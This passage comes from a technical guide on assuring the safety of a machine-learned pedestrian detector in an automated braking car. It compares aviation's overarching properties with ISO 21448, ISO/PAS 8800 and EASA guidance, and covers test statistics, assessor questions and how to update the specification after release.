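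Each of these changes might have saved the woman's life, but only the first involves what Uber's engineers wanted the software to do. Even if the requirements had said that people may cross anywhere, engineers would still have had to build software that classified her correctly. Companies also develop remedies already knowing how the accident happened. Cruise stated that its updated software would have kept the car stationary in San Francisco, but a remedy that works for a known accident can fail in one that differs slightly.

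To find out whether better specifications prevent accidents, researchers would have to compare projects that wrote them with similar projects that did not. Suppose there is one injury per five million miles without a better specification, and a better one would halve that rate. Researchers would need roughly 230 million miles of driving in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

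## Judging whether a specification is good enough

An assessor of the braking car cannot wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving. They must accept or reject the detector's specification even though it has gaps that no amount of money would close. Standards and regulators' guidance help, but they define a complete specification differently, and some of the guidance is still a draft.

### Three properties from aviation

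In December 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, brought experts together to look for a small set of properties that would justify approving any product for use on an aircraft. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA memorandum, defines the three that emerged:

- **Intent:** The "defined intended behavior" captures the "desired behavior" correctly and completely.
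- **Correctness:** Under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation does what the defined intended behaviour lays down.
- **Innocuity:** If the defined intended behaviour does not require some part of the implementation, that part has no unacceptable impact.

The desired behaviour consists of the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. The defined intended behaviour is the record of those needs and constraints. For the detector, it includes the limits on misses and false reports, the labelling guide and the prohibitions.

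Holloway avoids the words "requirement" and "verification" because people tend to ignore a written definition of a word they think they know. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses these words, and defines Intent to mean that the specifications are correct and complete with respect to the requirements. The difference matters if the safety assessment identified a danger to wheelchair users but the car's requirements omit them. The omission violates Holloway's version of Intent, but a specification that faithfully refines the faulty requirements still satisfies Bloomfield and Rushby's, so the omission has to be found by validating the requirements separately. An assessor should ask which version an applicant is using.

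The memorandum is not official guidance, and Holloway concedes that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient. The properties also don't work as a checklist. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* explains that people have not yet agreed on the safety objectives for a new technology, so the applicant has to propose objectives and argue for them.

### Where a learned function strains each property

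**Intent** rests on the assumption that stakeholders know enough to express the desired behaviour. Holloway lets applicants state this assumption without justifying it. For a pedestrian detector they should have to justify it, because people can recognise a pedestrian much better than they can describe one. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by experts from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges for certification.

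The record does not have to be prose. Daw and Holloway mention a drone project in which a physical model replaced conventional requirements, and labelled images could serve a similar purpose. But the assessor should then ask for evidence that the record expresses what the stakeholders wanted, such as labels that several of them independently gave to the same difficult scenes. The definition also has a loophole. If no stakeholder has mentioned people climbing out of parked cars and the safety assessment does not cover them, the desired behaviour does not include them, and a record that omits them can still count as complete.

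**Correctness** is whether the product matches the record. Because every detector makes errors, the record has to include a permitted miss rate, and the check has to be statistical. The check covers foreseeable operating conditions, meaning all known normal and abnormal ones. Holloway warns against dismissing conditions as too improbable and against demanding every condition anyone could imagine, and considers the first mistake more dangerous. A person under an umbrella at dusk is a known condition, so the braking team cannot excuse missing that person as unforeseeable.

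**Innocuity** is the hardest property to check in the usual way. Reviewers of a conventional program can trace each piece of code to a requirement and examine whatever is left. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a project that needs only the trigonometric functions but installs a whole library. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) points out that nobody can map the parameters in a network's intermediate layers to requirements. Developers often start from a network trained for another purpose, so a detector may well contain leftovers, but nobody can find and remove them. Assessors have to test for unwanted behaviour instead, and can find only the dependencies that somebody thought to test for. For example, they can remove zebra crossings from images and check whether the detector still finds the people.

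Properties such as generalisation, a network's performance on inputs it was not trained on, belong under all three headings. According to Daw and Holloway, the required performance on new inputs is part of Intent, and testing it is part of Correctness. The argument that the system stays safe on inputs outside the tested range is part of Innocuity.

Their survey of case studies includes a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. The researchers could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because of doubts about how representative the data were. They could still establish Innocuity because a wrong output is harmless if the rest of the aircraft can tolerate it. Innocuity is harder to establish for the pedestrian detector, because a false report can make the car brake hard. Paul, Prince and colleagues have since tried the properties on a far more critical function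 in a report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026). "DAL A" is the assurance level for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

### What the car standards require

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for the safety of the intended functionality, defines an insufficiency of specification as a specification that contributes to hazardous behaviour under a triggering condition, such as a low sun or an umbrella at dusk. The term also covers a specification that contributes to a failure to prevent, or detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking at a phone because the car brakes by itself.

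A gap is therefore an insufficiency only if it can contribute to harm. A specification without a gap can also be insufficient. For example, Cruise's rule for side impacts covered the San Francisco accident, but following it made the accident worse. Daw and Holloway relate this standard to Innocuity. A missing requirement fits better under Intent, because it is a fault in the record. An assessor who files it under Innocuity may look for extra behaviour in the network when they should ask the safety manager what the guide left out.

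ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked case for the British Standards Institution, reports that developers must specify a "complete and consistent set of AI safety requirements". Other clauses make this less impossible than it sounds:

- Each refined requirement must trace to a safety requirement from the car, an assumption or a critical scenario, or else to a possible cause of inadequate behaviour.
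- The developers must justify that the refined requirements are reasonable for achieving the car's safety requirements or for preventing or mitigating inadequate behaviour.
- They must tell the people responsible for the whole car where the AI system falls short, or meets its requirements for only part of its inputs.

In practice, the set has to cover all known hazards and causes, and the developers have to disclose known failures. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) adds that ISO/PAS 8800 takes the requirements for the whole car as given and provides no specific method for connecting them to the learned component. A team can therefore follow the document carefully and still start from the wrong requirements.

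The worked case concerns the stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues also describe. This simplified illustration is useful practice for an assessor because some of its requirements would need rewriting before anyone could approve them. For example, where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that the component must report no stop sign in more than 99 per cent of such frames. Read literally, it allows false reports in up to 99 per cent of them. A third possible meaning is that it forbids only false reports that the network scores above 0.99.

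The data requirements are vague in important places. The car is meant for British roads, but the images come from Germany. The team removed the signs that Britain does not use, which satisfies the requirement that every sign in the images be British. But this did not add the British signs missing from the German images, and because British traffic keeps to the left, signs tend to appear in a different part of the picture. Another requirement is that images be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's camera, which the team checked by comparing the performance and resolution of the two cameras.

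The robustness requirement is a mean average precision of 0.90 in all conditions from no fog to high fog. In tests with artificial haze, the chosen network reached 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The people who design the rest of the car need to know that limit and how thick a real fog it corresponds to. Hawkins derives the component's requirements from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles but does not give the number, so a reader cannot check whether finding the sign in 95 per cent of frames is enough.

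### Where the other rules stand

The National Academies cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. Technical reports provide information but set no requirements, so nobody can claim compliance with this one. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as its successor.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chose to write general guidance before approving the first applications, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration learns from individual applications as companies submit them. In its guidance, EASA asks applicants to show that their data are complete and representative for the operational design domain. In November 2025, it published for consultation a first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI.

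The aviation industry is writing its own document, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The two bodies responsible for it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), said in slides from August 2025 that they aimed to publish it in June 2026. Kirov's keynote at a 2026 conference, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, still described it as under development. An assessor should look for the final text before accepting a claim that a product complies with it.

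| Document | Status | What has to be complete |
|---|---|---|
| Overarching Properties | NASA memorandum of 2019, not official guidance | The record of what stakeholders, regulations and the safety assessment demand |
| ISO 21448 | International standard | The specification, as far as a gap could contribute to harm |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification | The AI safety requirements, with known shortfalls reported |
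| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, successor in preparation | No binding demand |
| EASA's guidance | Rules proposed in 2025 | The data, relative to the operational design domain |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | In development in 2026 | Depends on the final text |

The documents also define AI differently. Nolte and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 includes only models that human knowledge does not completely define. That covers the braking car's detector but not its tracker, which is a conventional program. The researchers consider the definition in the European Union's AI Act broad enough to include complex rule-based software as well. The assessor should have the applicant state which parts of the car each document covers, so that no part is left uncovered.

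### How much may remain unknown

A team that satisfies all these documents will still not know everything about its detector. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine the gaps between the assurance of AI-based systems and that of conventional ones. They trace these gaps to causes of uncertainty in the safety argument and propose extensions to conventional methods, which they say may together reduce the gaps somewhat.

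Nolte and colleagues, who build on Burton and Herd's account of uncertainty, argue that some uncertainty is unavoidable in an open environment, so developers have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable to society. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, wants the people who build, assess and approve a system to make their understanding of it, and of the residual uncertainty, an explicit part of the decision. He worries that automatically generated safety documents can look coherent even when nobody has really understood them. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, covers ways of dealing with uncertainty in AI systems.

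For the braking car, an open statement of uncertainty might read: "We have shown a miss rate below 10^-3 for encounters like those in our test. We have not shown it for wheelchair users after dark, because the test included only 60 of them. We do not know how often heavy spray blinds the camera and the radar together." An assessor can act on each of these sentences, but not on a general remark that AI systems involve uncertainty or a warning in the manual that the car may not detect every pedestrian.

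Bloomfield and Rushby describe a stricter tradition, which they call the dependability perspective, that requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a learned component's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. On this view, engineers should trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards" that keep the system safe when that component fails.

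Their case for understanding a system is partly arithmetical. If a system has run for n hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a one in two chance of running another n hours without one. To support a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, as for critical functions on airliners, assessors would need about 10^9 hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years. They need less testing if they understand the system. If good engineering has made them 95 per cent confident that it contains no dangerous faults, then after n hours without a failure, another 10n are likely.

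By the same reasoning, the braking car's limit of 10^-7 failures per hour requires about 10^7 hours, which is 14 months of continuous driving for 1,000 cars. The tenfold reduction would shorten this to six weeks. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with learned components may not qualify for the reduction, since nobody can justify the initial 95 per cent.

The two positions can lead to opposite decisions about the same car. The illustrative design allows the camera to miss 10^-3 of encounters and the radar 10^-2, which together meet the limit of 10^-5 if their misses are independent. An assessor who accepts stated uncertainty can approve this design, given good evidence for both rates and for their independence. An assessor who gives the learned detector no credit must assume the camera misses everyone. The radar would then have to meet the 10^-5 limit alone, and its allowed miss rate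 is 1,000 times too high.

Few real decisions are that stark. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard often needs machine learning to perceive the road, for example to distinguish a pedestrian from a cardboard box, and they describe a spectrum of how much credit a learned component gets. The 2024 and 2026 papers also share an author, and knowing exactly what one does not know is a kind of understanding. A reasonable policy for the braking car is to demand near-complete understanding of the tracker and the braking program, where conventional methods can provide it, and to credit the detector only with what its test evidence supports.

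### Questions about the pedestrian detector

An assessor can turn these criteria into questions. They should reject the specification if they find any of the problems in the last column, until the team has dealt with them.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Finding that should lead to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the detector should do? | Named people, and their decisions on disputed scenes | Nobody has the authority to settle a dispute |
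| Does each limit follow from a hazard? | A dated derivation from failures per hour to misses per encounter | The team relaxed a limit after measuring the detector, without a safety reason |
| Do different readers reach the same verdict? | Several people's independent answers for the same difficult scenes | A sentence has a second reading that permits dangerous behaviour |
| What is still undecided? | A list of such scenes, with the car's response to each | A known dangerous scene has no planned response |
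| Could a useless detector pass? | Results for one that never reports anyone and one that always does | Either of them passes |
| Does the evidence cover every listed group? | Encounters and misses for each group | The team claims a limit for a group that it hardly tested |
| Do the camera and the radar fail together? | The radar's results in encounters that the camera missed | The team assumes independence without such results |
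| What does the detector do that nobody asked for? | Tests with changed backgrounds, posters and reflections | It depends on the background, and nothing else in the car compensates |
| Do people know when it fails? | Drivers' and engineers' predictions, compared with the logs | Drivers expect help where the car gives none, and the team has no remedy |
| How will the team notice a false assumption after release? | Quantities to monitor, and values that trigger action | Misses on the road would leave no trace |

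A car may still be acceptable after a claim about it is rejected. Suppose the detector has no misses in 2,995 encounters, 60 of them with wheelchair users after dark. The result supports the limit of 10^-3 for the overall mix of encounters. For the 60 alone, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9 per cent, nearly 50 times the limit for each group. The team can test about 2,900 more such encounters or give the car another way to detect these people. It could also withdraw the claim for this group, but then somebody has to decide whether a car without that assurance may go on sale.

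The assessor also needs to estimate how much the specification omits. One method comes from biologists, who estimate the number of animals in a forest by catching some twice. Two groups independently list dangerous scenes for the braking car. For example, if the first group lists 40 scenes and the second 30, with 24 on both lists, and every scene is equally easy to think of, there are about 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 scenes in all. The groups have found 46 of them, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to think of the obvious scenes and overlook the same strange ones. A small overlap between the lists is still a clear sign that most scenes have yet to be found.

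If the search reveals a gap the team could have closed, such as the omission of umbrellas, the assessor should send the specification back. For vehicles that do not exist yet, the assessor can only demand a plan for noticing and responding to them.

### Updating the specification after release

Under Holloway's scheme, an applicant has to show that the product has the three properties when seeking approval. He expects that the applicant would probably have to show this again later, but he leaves the matter aside. An assessor of a car cannot leave it aside, because traffic changes. Nolte and colleagues argue that if evidence from the road shows that developers underestimated a risk, they must re-evaluate the system and send out an update. In severe cases, the developers should be able to ground the fleet until they have solved the problem.

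The braking team first has to find the pedestrians the detector missed. They leave no box in the log, so the team can search for moments when the detector reported nobody but the driver braked hard or the radar detected someone, and then look at the images. This will not find every miss, so the team should also follow accident reports and watch for new kinds of vehicles and changes in how people cross the road.

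Suppose the search reveals that the detector misses 5 per cent of people on electric scooters, which breaks the limit that applies to each group even while scooters are rare. An orderly update could proceed as follows:

1. Save the evidence together with the versions of the network, the labelling guide and the requirements that applied at the time.
2. Choose a temporary measure, such as a narrower operational design domain or a notice to drivers.
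3. Decide what the detector should have done, and change the written rule before changing the network. Record who decided and why.
4. Find every label, limit and test that depends on the rule, and correct the test data as well as the training data.
5. Retrain the network and repeat the whole acceptance test on new encounters, because retraining can damage behaviour that used to be right.
6. Tell assessors and drivers what has changed, and check their predictions again.

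The new rule may affect more than the detector. In the National Academies' example of a new kind of vehicle, the developers collect data for training and verification, retrain the perception system, and change how the car plans its path. Scooters move faster than people on foot, so the braking car's tracker and braking program may need new requirements too.

The temporary measure depends on the fault. Grounding a driverless taxi prevents it from hitting anyone, but switching off emergency braking removes protection for every pedestrian the detector would have found. If the detector misses some scooter riders, the team should normally leave the system on while it prepares the update. If the detector starts reporting pedestrians who are not there, the car may brake hard in front of other vehicles, and switching the function off may be safer. The specification should state who makes that decision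 and what evidence they need, so that this is settled before the first accident.
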